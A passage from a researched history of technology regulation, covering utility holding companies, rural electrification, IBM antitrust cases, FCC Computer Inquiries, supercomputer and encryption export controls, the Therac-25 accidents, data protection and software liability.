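On balance, the evidence suggests that electricity companies supported state commissions mainly because commissions protected them, and that customers probably did not see large early gains. But in states without a commission, cities usually regulated prices in some form, so none of these studies compares a commission with an unregulated monopoly.

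### The companies above the companies

Commissions regulated the company that sold the electricity, but in the 1920s the holding companies above it increasingly made the real decisions. A holding company owns enough shares in other companies to control them. If a company raises half its money from bondholders and other investors without votes, and half from voting shares, someone who buys half the voting shares controls it with a quarter of its capital. If the buyer is a holding company that raised its money the same way, whoever controls it needs only a sixteenth, and with one more layer only a sixty-fourth. An investor with $1 million could then control $64 million worth of power stations. Some groups had as many as ten layers, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*, and by the early 1930s three groups controlled about 47 per cent of the country's electricity.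 Insull's companies apparently controlled about an eighth, the historian Harold Platt told PBS.

The layers of ownership let holding companies get around the price formula. A holding company could sell engineering or management services to its own subsidiary at a high price, which the subsidiary counted as an operating cost. It could also inflate the value of the subsidiary's property, which raised the capital on which the subsidiary earned a return. Geddes, in *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, lists both practices among the causes of the collapse, although he opposes the law that followed. Abel (1999), in *Electricity Restructuring Background*, says that individual states could not effectively regulate the finances of groups that operated in many states.

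The structure was also fragile. Every layer had to pay its bondholders before anything reached the layer above, so a modest fall in earnings at the bottom could wipe out the income at the top. Several groups failed in the Depression, including Insull's in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings.

In 1935 Congress passed the Federal Power Act, which let a federal commission regulate wholesale sales of electricity between states, and the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which put the holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) describes the second law as a response to "widespread abuses". The text of that law, *P.U.H.C.A. of 1935*, calls for eliminating such companies "as soon as practicable", apart from stated exceptions, which opponents of the law called the death sentence. *Organizational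 Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) finds that over 40 per cent of the firms studied became independent as a result.

Some economists think Congress went too far. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, found that shares in both the holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the bill's prospects improved, which suggests that the subsidiaries' outside shareholders had been gaining from the arrangement. Share prices are weak evidence of how customers fared, though, since shareholders may well gain when customers are overcharged. The law lasted seventy years, until its repeal took effect in February 2006. *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006) reports that the SEC had first recommended repeal more than 25 years earlier.

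### Farms without power

The duty to serve had not helped most farmers. In 1930, only about a tenth of American farms got electricity from a power station. Morris Cooke, an engineer and the first head of the Rural Electrification Administration, blamed this on the companies' policies for extending lines into the countryside. In *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935), he complained that they treated a farmer as a small household customer and overlooked how much power a farm could use.

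President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 with $100 million to lend. At first the agency hoped to work through private power companies, but their proposal would have cost more than its budget and still left many areas without power, according to the Richmond Fed. The companies also said that farmers would not use enough electricity unless someone helped them pay for wiring and appliances. Congress accepted that point, and the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 let the agency lend for both wiring and appliances. The Act also made the agency permanent and gave preference to cooperatives and public bodies. Many farmers formed cooperatives, which borrowed the money and built the lines. About 35 per cent of farm homes had electricity in 1941 and nearly 80 per cent in 1950. Rising farm incomes and cheap power from new federal dams presumably helped.

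### Britain buys the system and sells it again

Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out a private electricity supplier after 21 years. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888 because investors were staying away. By the 1920s, hundreds of local suppliers, municipal and private, ran small stations, and electricity cost more in Britain than in the United States. Larger stations would have produced cheaper electricity, but they needed a national grid, which nobody was building.

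In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, a public corporation that built and ran Britain's grid. This avoided the problem that a private company would have wanted a guaranteed return before building a grid whose prices the state would control, and would then have had little reason to spend carefully. The Board borrowed at fixed interest without a state guarantee. It left the power stations with their owners, but it chose which ones should run and took power from the most efficient first. By the mid-1930s Britain had largely caught up with American practice.

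After the war the Labour government nationalised the rest of the industry, taking over the local suppliers in April 1948. British customers now depended on ministers and public managers instead of a commission. Public ownership suited the years of rapid building, but by the 1980s critics complained of high running costs and political pressure on the industry to support British manufacturers.

The Conservative government broke up the industry in 1990 and began selling it. Power stations would compete, while a regulator controlled charges for using the wires. It generally set those charges for several years at a time, in line with inflation, so a company that cut its costs could keep the savings until the next review. This was a deliberate departure from the American formula. The United States was also opening power generation to competition, through laws passed in 1978 and 1992. Both countries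 had come to see the wires, but not the power stations, as a natural monopoly.

### Why these rules came so late

New York insurers set wiring rules in 1881. The first commissions with full powers over prices came in 1907, and the federal laws on holding companies and farms came more than fifty years after the insurers' rules. Massachusetts and Britain introduced controls before 1907, but these were either weak or dealt with who should own the supply.

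Part of the reason is that a badly wired lamp can burn down a house even if no other house in the city has electricity, while a monopoly over electricity does little harm until people find it hard to do without. Only 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907, so the first commissions came before most households depended on it. The main customers then were businesses and streetcar lines.

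Who loses money also matters. Every fire cost an insurer a large sum, and insurers already had associations that could write rules. An overcharge cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little for most people to organise over. Stigler argued in 1971 that a small group with a lot at stake will usually beat a large group with little at stake. His argument fits the commissions of 1907 quite well, since they spread quickly only after the companies had decided they wanted them.

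## Who controlled computers as they spread from a few offices to every desk?

No American state set up a commission to fix the price of computing. The first customers were large firms and government offices, which could afford lawyers, and computer makers didn't need a franchise to dig up the streets. But IBM came to dominate the business, and the federal government sued it under antitrust law, the law against monopolies.

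### IBM and its customers

IBM had grown large by leasing tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, and it refused to sell them. In January 1952 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the leases restricted how customers could use a machine, alter it or attach other equipment. An electricity company had no such control over what people plugged in. By 1955 IBM was also leasing its computers and not selling them, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination*.

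IBM settled in January 1956 without a trial. The consent decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), which a federal court in New York approved, required it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, on terms that did not favour leasing. IBM had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repairers, and license its patents to anyone who applied, in most cases for a reasonable royalty. It could no longer forbid customers to experiment with a machine or require them to disclose what they used it for. It also had to move its service bureaus, which processed other firms' data for a fee, into a separate company that could not use the IBM name or share IBM's staff.

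In 1994, IBM asked the court to end the decree. By then, other firms had built businesses on leasing and repairing IBM computers, and some customers could not practically move their programs to another make of computer. The department therefore agreed in 1996 only to a gradual phase-out, ending in July 2001.

But the decree did not end IBM's dominance. In January 1969 the department sued again, this time to break the company up. It put IBM's share of the revenue from general-purpose computers at about 70 per cent. Its charges included that IBM sold hardware and software for a single price, and that it launched "fighting machines", which it expected to earn little, to keep customers from buying a rival's product. The trial opened in 1975 and ran for six years, and IBM called 856 witnesses. In January 1982 the department dropped the case. William Baxter, the official in charge, said IBM still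 had a very substantial market share but that the evidence of unlawful conduct was "very, very weak", according to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995).

By then IBM had long since stopped charging a single price for its computers, software and programming help. In the 1960s a customer who leased a mainframe, a large computer that served a whole organisation, got IBM's programs and programmers with it, so independent software firms had to compete with programs that looked free. IBM's general counsel thought the company would lose if it had to defend this in court. Late in 1968 its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to separate software and programming help from the computers, hoping to avoid the suit. On 23 June 1969 IBM offered seventeen programs for lease on their own.

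Tim Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) credits the antitrust case with helping to create an independent software industry. But IBM announced the change a month before the government sued. Martin Goetz, a software executive whose firm sued IBM in April 1969, said in an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2013) that he had not heard the announcement. So the threat of a suit prompted the change, and the thirteen years of litigation that followed mainly discouraged IBM from reversing it. Members of IBM's task force on the change remembered it starting as a legal necessity and becoming a business opportunity, according to the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Grad, Burton and Hugh Williams oral history* (1985).

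Wu concedes that software firms also needed a common machine to write for, which IBM's System/360 gave them, and that cheaper minicomputers helped. The industry also grew slowly, with US sales of packaged software still only $5.9 billion in 1987. Fear of a lawsuit probably explains why IBM separated its software in 1969, but it is much harder to say how long the industry would otherwise have waited.

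IBM lost control of the personal computer. Its cheapest computers in the 1960s had cost over $100,000, but by the late 1970s Apple and others were selling machines for under $2,000. IBM wanted its own model within a year, so it bought a processor from Intel and an operating system, the program that runs all the others, from Microsoft. The licence left Microsoft free to sell the same system to anyone. Compaq and other firms then reproduced the one important part that IBM owned and sold machines that ran the same software. IBM also turned down a chance to buy a tenth of Microsoft in 1986.

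Wu attributes some of this restraint to fear of the antitrust lawyers. The head of the team said he used outside parts for speed. That is believable, but it doesn't explain the lack of an exclusive licence, which would have been no slower. Either way, much of IBM's power over the desktop passed to Microsoft. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems.

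### The telephone line and what travels over it

Computers in different buildings needed telephone lines to exchange data, and AT&T owned most of the lines. As a common carrier, a telephone company had to serve everyone at published prices, much as an electricity company did. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the first of three "Computer Inquiries" to decide whether the same rules should cover firms that processed data over those lines.

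In 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing services, because it found that many firms already sold them and nothing stopped more from entering the market. It worried more about the telephone companies, which might give competitors worse lines or use telephone customers' money to undercut them. A carrier that wanted to sell data processing therefore had to do so through a separate affiliate and treat that affiliate and its rivals alike. This remedy resembled the one for IBM's service bureaus. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), an FCC staff paper, describes the FCC's decisions.

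Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, explains that the first inquiry tried to separate computers that ran the telephone network from computers at the ends of the lines. That division was hard to maintain once the same machine could do both jobs, so in 1980 the second inquiry classified services instead of machines. The FCC regulated "basic" service, which only moved information from one place to another. It did not regulate "enhanced" service, which processed the customer's information on the way, added to it, or let the customer use stored information. A call to a voicemail system, for example, is a basic service, while the stored messages are an enhanced one. The third inquiry kept this distinction but replaced the requirement for separate affiliates with accounting rules and similar safeguards.

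The FCC made two other decisions that mattered for the internet. AT&T had barred customers from attaching any equipment it did not supply. In 1968 the FCC struck down that rule in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a mobile radio, and from 1975 anyone could connect equipment that met published technical standards. Households could then buy a modem, which sends a computer's data over a telephone line, without asking the telephone company. In the early 1980s the FCC exempted enhanced services from the access charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones. The exemption later let internet providers rent ordinary business lines, and by 1999 hundreds of them offered unlimited dial-up access for under $20 a month.

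Oxman thinks the internet would probably not have developed without the equipment rules, but he worked for the FCC and the claim can't be tested. Cannon's more cautious view, that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success, seems right. Oxman's term for the policy, "unregulation", omits the FCC's restrictions on the telephone companies, which left internet providers free to do as they liked.

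The arrangement depended on a regulated line underneath the service. Cable companies owned their lines and sold internet access over them as a single product. The FCC classed this product as an unregulated information service, and the Supreme Court upheld that classification in the 2005 Brand X case. The FCC treated the telephone companies' broadband the same way that year. Rich, in *Brand X and the Wireline Broadband Report and Order*, calls these decisions the beginning of the end for the old distinction between regulated transmission and unregulated information services. The advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that the distinction had always assumed regulated transmission would exist. The FCC brought broadband back under common-carrier rules in 2015, removed it from them in 2017 and tried to restore them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down that last attempt in January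 2025.

### A speed limit for exports

The United States also tried to control who could have a powerful computer. Such machines help to design nuclear weapons and simulate explosions, although simulations are of limited use without data from real tests. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure estimated a computer's top speed, and real programs ran more slowly.

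In 1993 the Commerce Department restricted exports of computers starting at 12.5 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) and classed those rated at 195 or more as supercomputers, according to a press report, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. That September the Clinton administration announced plans for much higher thresholds, exactly the ones industry lobbyists had asked for. The first official step was smaller. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the supercomputer threshold from 195, and the licensing threshold was 1,500 when the government next changed it.

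The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) reformed export controls on computers in January 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the resulting four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered most of Asia, Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe. Tier 3 included Russia, China and other countries of concern, with a lower limit on unlicensed sales to military buyers. The government essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

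The limits stayed the same until August 1999, then rose five times in two and a half years. Rules in the Federal Register (1999) and from the Bureau of Export Administration in March 2000 made the first two increases, and the bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) made the third that October. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) describes the fourth, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the fifth.

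| Date of rule or announcement | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers | Tier 3 limit, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August 2000) |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 | 190,000 |

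In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000. This brought American rules into line with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate such controls.

A fixed limit could not have lasted. Under Moore's law, as engineers usually put it at the time, computers doubled in speed about every 18 months. Suppose an ordinary machine runs at one eighth of the limit. After 18 months it runs at a quarter, after three years at a half, and after four and a half years it reaches the limit. In general:

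years until ordinary machines reach the limit = 1.5 × log₂(limit ÷ their present speed)

Doubling the limit therefore keeps it above the speed of ordinary computers for only another 18 months, and even a tenfold increase does so for only about five years. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in Moscow would have required a licence.

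Faster chips explain only part of the increase in the export threshold, however. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years. If the threshold had doubled every 18 months, it would have risen about fortyfold. The rest of the increase came from machines with more processors and from the government's willingness to allow more of them to be exported.

GAO thought the government had relaxed export controls too easily. Officials had relied on a 1995 Stanford University study, which argued that computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO found no data to support that conclusion, and found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. Licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese customer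 was civilian or military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice of sales to tier 3 countries and officials to check the machines afterwards. Inspectors could confirm a computer's location but not what it was calculating, and China did not always allow the visits.

The government was too hasty again in 2002. It justified the limit of 190,000 by saying that ten manufacturers would soon sell computers that fast, but when GAO asked them, only one was making such a machine.

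The limit also had a weakness that no forecast could fix. In the worked example, a buyer would not have to wait four and a half years, because linking eight of the ordinary machines would match the limit on paper at once. GAO's *Export Controls* reported in December 2000 that such clusters already exceeded the new thresholds. Defense Department analysts replied in 2001 that a cluster was not as capable as a single powerful computer, which was true for some military work. The limit could still keep the best individual machines scarce, but not computing power in general.

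The government abandoned MTOPS in April 2006. The old formula counted the short calculations that cheap chips used for sound and video. This could double a machine's score, so ordinary computers ranked alongside specialised ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) counted only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit weapons research, and by 0.3 for the rest. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The bureau set the limit high enough to exempt lower-end machines, partly because China had already built large clusters from ordinary parts. Some AI laws have since set numerical thresholds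 too, based on the computing used to train a model.

### Encryption leaves the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Licensing was workable while the buyers were mostly armies, embassies and banks, which bought special equipment from a few firms.

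In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators examined Zimmermann's case for about three years and closed it in January 1996 without charging him.

The government let companies export weak encryption more freely than strong encryption, and it measured strength by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a strong version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version in eight days using idle computers.

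Meanwhile, in April 1993, the White House had announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to permit strong encryption in telephones while still letting the government listen in. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy of it between two agencies. With every call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority to tap the line could read the serial number, get both halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and use them to decrypt the key for the call.

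The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw. The chip checked the block of data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying false blocks until one passed, usually within an hour. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the block would be useless to the police. Fixing the flaw would not have made people want the chip, which was already failing for lack of buyers.

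In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent under $250,000 building a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government allowed firms to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

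### Few sellers and many copies

The Commerce Department noticed part of this pattern. In *High Performance Computers*, it reported no particular trouble enforcing limits on the most advanced machines, because a few companies made them in small numbers, but limits on mass-market machines were hard to enforce. The Stanford study had tried to identify when a computer moves from the first group to the second, based on its power, size and price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units the makers sold, and whether they sold through dealers. It estimated that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. GAO was right that the study never proved these figures, but the list fits encryption well because software has no size, costs nothing to copy and needs no dealer.

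The IBM decree and the Computer Inquiries fit the pattern less neatly. They restricted companies rather than products, and a rule against IBM is no harder to enforce when it has a million customers than when it has a thousand. The IBM decree became less effective when power shifted to Microsoft, and the Computer Inquiries did when it shifted to the owners of broadband lines. The government's aim was also different, because it wanted computing to spread and was trying to stop one firm from deciding how.

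Officials who wanted to restrict a product therefore kept looking for a part of the technology that only a few companies still controlled. The United States narrowed its export limits to the fastest computers, and from 2022 it added limits on the advanced chips that few companies can make. In 1994 Congress had similarly required telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap. That law did not make companies unscramble messages that customers had encrypted themselves, so investigators turned to phone makers. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and Apple refused. The FBI withdrew the case after it paid someone else to break into the phone.

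## Who answered for harm done by computers and software?

Antitrust decrees and export limits determined who could sell or own a computer, but they did nothing for people injured by computers. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability because nobody was answering for a growing amount of harm. She thought people should answer for harm they caused through their own fault, whether or not a court made them pay.

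Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for such harm, and revisited them with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022). One is "many hands". Companies write software in teams, build it from other companies' parts and run it on someone else's hardware, so the person closest to an accident is often not the one whose decision caused it. Another is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of any large program, which makes an error look like bad luck when it may be somebody's fault. A third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Once people have that explanation, they tend to stop looking for a human one. The last is ownership without liability, with software firms claiming strong property rights over their programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs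 did.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for cancer patients, made by AECL, a company the Canadian government owned. Hospitals installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target and passed the X-rays through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, it hit the patient directly.

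An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

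In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during most of that time, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear that the patient was already getting up to fetch help. He was due 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

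AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They told the clinic that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died in May. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will, which took practice because the fault depended on fast typing.

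Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, and most of her barriers to accountability appear in the record. Responsibility was spread among AECL, a clinic with a broken intercom, an operator who pressed a key and the French company whose early software AECL had adapted. In one lawsuit, no AECL employee who was questioned could say what training the lone programmer had, and the case settled before the lawyers could take the programmer's testimony.

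For a long time AECL blamed causes other than the computer. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it settled on a faulty switch, although its engineers never managed to make the switch fail, and it claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Most later accounts instead blamed "a software error". Leveson and Turner consider this misleading, because the Therac-20 contained the same error and injured nobody. When students at the University of Chicago entered data in unusual ways on a Therac-20, they only blew its fuses.

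They also agree with programmers that complex software will always have another bug, but conclude that engineers must therefore build machines in which one bug cannot kill anyone. This seems the right response to the barrier about bugs, since a maker who knows that errors are inevitable has more reason to plan for them.

The barrier of ownership without liability is less clear in this case. AECL treated the software design as its property and refused to show hospitals the code, but it did not escape liability. Patients and their families sued, and AECL settled. People could already sue over a machine that burned them, whatever controlled it.

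Regulators were slow to learn of the accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not tested the machine before sale, because AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers had to report accidents but hospitals did not, and Congress's auditors later found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 per cent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Canadian officials had asked AECL for extra safeguards in November 1985, but the company had made only some of the changes.

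The FDA learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department and declared the machine defective in May 1986. By then AECL had told hospitals to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA made AECL write to the hospitals again because its first letter had not mentioned the defect or the danger. While AECL was still revising its repair plan, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose through a different bug. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the software skipped a check on the turntable.

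In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and insisted on a hardware lock for the turntable. An official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. Leveson and Turner describe how the physicists who used the machines met AECL and the regulators that March and agreed on a list of repairs in one day. The advice to stop routine treatment lasted until August, 26 months after the first overdose. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report such accidents too.

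### Personal data

Harm from a wrong database entry can be harder to notice than a radiation burn, because someone refused a loan may never learn the reason. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a code for all computerised records about people. Under the code, no organisation would be allowed to keep such records in secret. People would be able to see and correct their own records, and to stop an organisation from reusing information for a new purpose without their consent. Record holders would have to keep the records reliable and prevent misuse.

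Congress applied most of this to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, but regulated private firms one kind of record at a time. It had passed a law on credit reports in 1970, and it passed one on video rentals in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented. Laws on medical records and on data about young children online followed in 1996 and 1998. Each statute set fairly precise rules for a particular trade, but covered only uses that legislators had already noticed. The medical rules bind doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not the maker of a fitness app that stores the same heart readings.

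European governments wrote general data protection laws. The German state of Hesse passed the first in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The European Union adopted a common framework in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Under it, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". A controller needs a legal ground for using the data, must state its purpose, and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Regulators can fine a controller up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more.

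Naming a controller addresses the problem of many hands, because one party has to answer whatever the machine or industry. The law also covered fitness apps without being rewritten. Its weakness is that terms such as "legitimate interests" are vague. They have to fit both a hospital and an advertising network, so firms and regulators argue over what they require in each case. Before 2018, most national regulators could also impose only small fines, so the law was weaker than it looked.

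### Why software makers rarely paid

Neither approach did much for a customer whose software simply failed. Makers sold programs under a licence that offered them "as is" and usually limited any claim to the purchase price. Buyers accepted the licence by tearing open the wrapping, and later by clicking a button. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld a licence whose terms were inside the box, where buyers could not read them before paying.

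Licence terms could limit a software maker's liability even for a bug it knew about. The building contractor M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington State Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the program.

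Mortenson could not easily get around the licence by suing for negligence, because American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. The rule exists because one mistake can cost thousands of strangers money, and judges think businesses should divide such risks by contract. In most software failures, people lose money or time but nobody is injured, so customers had to rely on their contract, in which the maker had already disclaimed responsibility.

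The business magazine CFO reported that a panel of experts at the National Academy of Sciences had called for legislation to end the software industry's "special exemption" from product liability suits. The exemption was, more precisely, a mixture of contract terms and court-made rules, which would have made it hard to repeal. Maryland and Virginia had meanwhile adopted a model law that, by the magazine's account, let producers escape liability even for defects they knew about when they shipped the product. Free software is a harder case still, because courts are reluctant to hold a provider liable to people who paid nothing. The lawyer Jane Chong argues, in Spencer's summary on a campaign website, that users often do pay, with data that the provider then sells.

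Online services received immunity by statute. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that made no effort to remove abuse would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. Courts read it broadly. An anonymous AOL user had posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. In 1997 an appeals court held that AOL was immune even for posts it was slow to remove after a complaint.

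### The case for leniency, and its cost

Cooper and colleagues write that the software industry persuaded Congress that legal burdens would stifle a young business on which society's well-being depended. Any industry could make that argument, but software makers had better ones. One was that the cause of a failure is hard to trace. Zittrain (2006) pointed out in *The Generative Internet* that even a two-week-old PC holds so many programs from different sources that nobody can easily tell which one's maker is to blame for a crash. A PC has no equivalent of the electricity meter, which marks where one party's responsibility ends.

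Liability would also have fallen on people who could not bear it. Zittrain cites a 2004 estimate of about eighteen million amateur programmers worldwide, three times the number of professionals. Few of them could have bought insurance, and many useful programs started as someone's hobby. A similar argument supported Section 230, since a small website could hardly afford to check every comment or fight a lawsuit over each one.

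Software was less secure as a result. A maker that does not pay for a flaw has less reason to look for it before the sale, although it may still fear for its reputation. The victims are often people who never bought the product and have no contract with anyone involved. Zittrain describes a 2003 experiment in which a researcher connected a PC to the internet and made it look like a badly configured mail server. Spammers found it within ten hours, and sixty-six hours later they had tried to send mail through it to more than 3.3 million addresses. In January of that year, the Slammer worm infected 90 per cent of a particular kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes.

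Leniency does not explain all of this. Reported attacks roughly doubled each year from 1997 to 2003, but the number of computers online was also growing fast, and many owners ignored fixes that makers had already published. Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which means that a firm would pay without proof of fault. This rule is easy to apply to a machine like the Therac-25. It is harder to apply to a worm, because the software maker, the careless owner and the attacker could each have prevented the damage, and the attacker usually cannot be found.

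### Zittrain's prediction

Zittrain thought the insecurity came from the most valuable feature of the PC and the internet, that anyone can write a program and anyone else can run it. He called such technology "generative". His main example is the Morris worm, a small program released on 2 November 1988 by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris. It copied itself from one computer to another by guessing passwords and exploiting a known flaw. By the next morning it had slowed between 1,000 and 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet almost to a halt.

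Telephone engineers had faced a similar weakness in the early 1970s, when people found they could make free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box, because it sounded the tone that controlled long-distance lines. AT&T moved its control signals out of the channel that carried callers' voices. Internet engineers could not do the same without defeating the internet's purpose, which was to carry programs as well as data.

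Morris was the only person who answered for the worm. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The engineers who ran the network decided that the worm was not their problem and recommended better ethics. The Defense Department set up a centre to issue warnings. Zittrain thought the internet avoided worse harm for years mainly because virus writers had no way to make money, and because home computers connected only briefly, by telephone. Both conditions had changed by 2006.

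Zittrain (2008) predicted that frightened consumers would turn to what he called information appliances, which run only the programs their maker permits. He expected a mass movement of users to demand this lockdown. His example was TiVo, a television recorder that was really a locked PC. Such devices are reliable because the maker knows what they will do, but the maker also keeps control after the sale. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, the satellite company DirecTV sent out a signal that destroyed the access cards of customers who had tampered with their receivers. Governments could order makers to use the same power. Buyers would hardly notice the loss, because they would not miss programs that had never been written.

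He proposed that a maker's liability should increase with its control over the machine. A maker that decides which programs may run should answer for what goes wrong, and one that leaves its machine open should answer for less. This would reward openness and put the cost of harm on the firm that can prevent it.

### Locked phones and new duties

Much of the prediction came true with the iPhone. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, reviewed every app, and took up to 30 per cent of sales. iPhone owners could install almost nothing from anywhere else. Apple's control also gave governments a way to restrict what people could install, as Zittrain had feared. In 2017 Apple removed apps that evade internet censorship from its Chinese store, because Chinese law required it. The EU, by contrast, has made Apple allow other app stores there since 2024.

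Other parts of the prediction were less accurate. Outside programmers wrote millions of apps for locked phones, so invention continued even though a gatekeeper limited their freedom. Buyers also seem to have wanted convenience more than protection from viruses. The open PC survived, even though attacks grew far more destructive than Morris's. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment. Microsoft had published the fix two months earlier, so unpatched machines were still the weak point almost thirty years after Morris.

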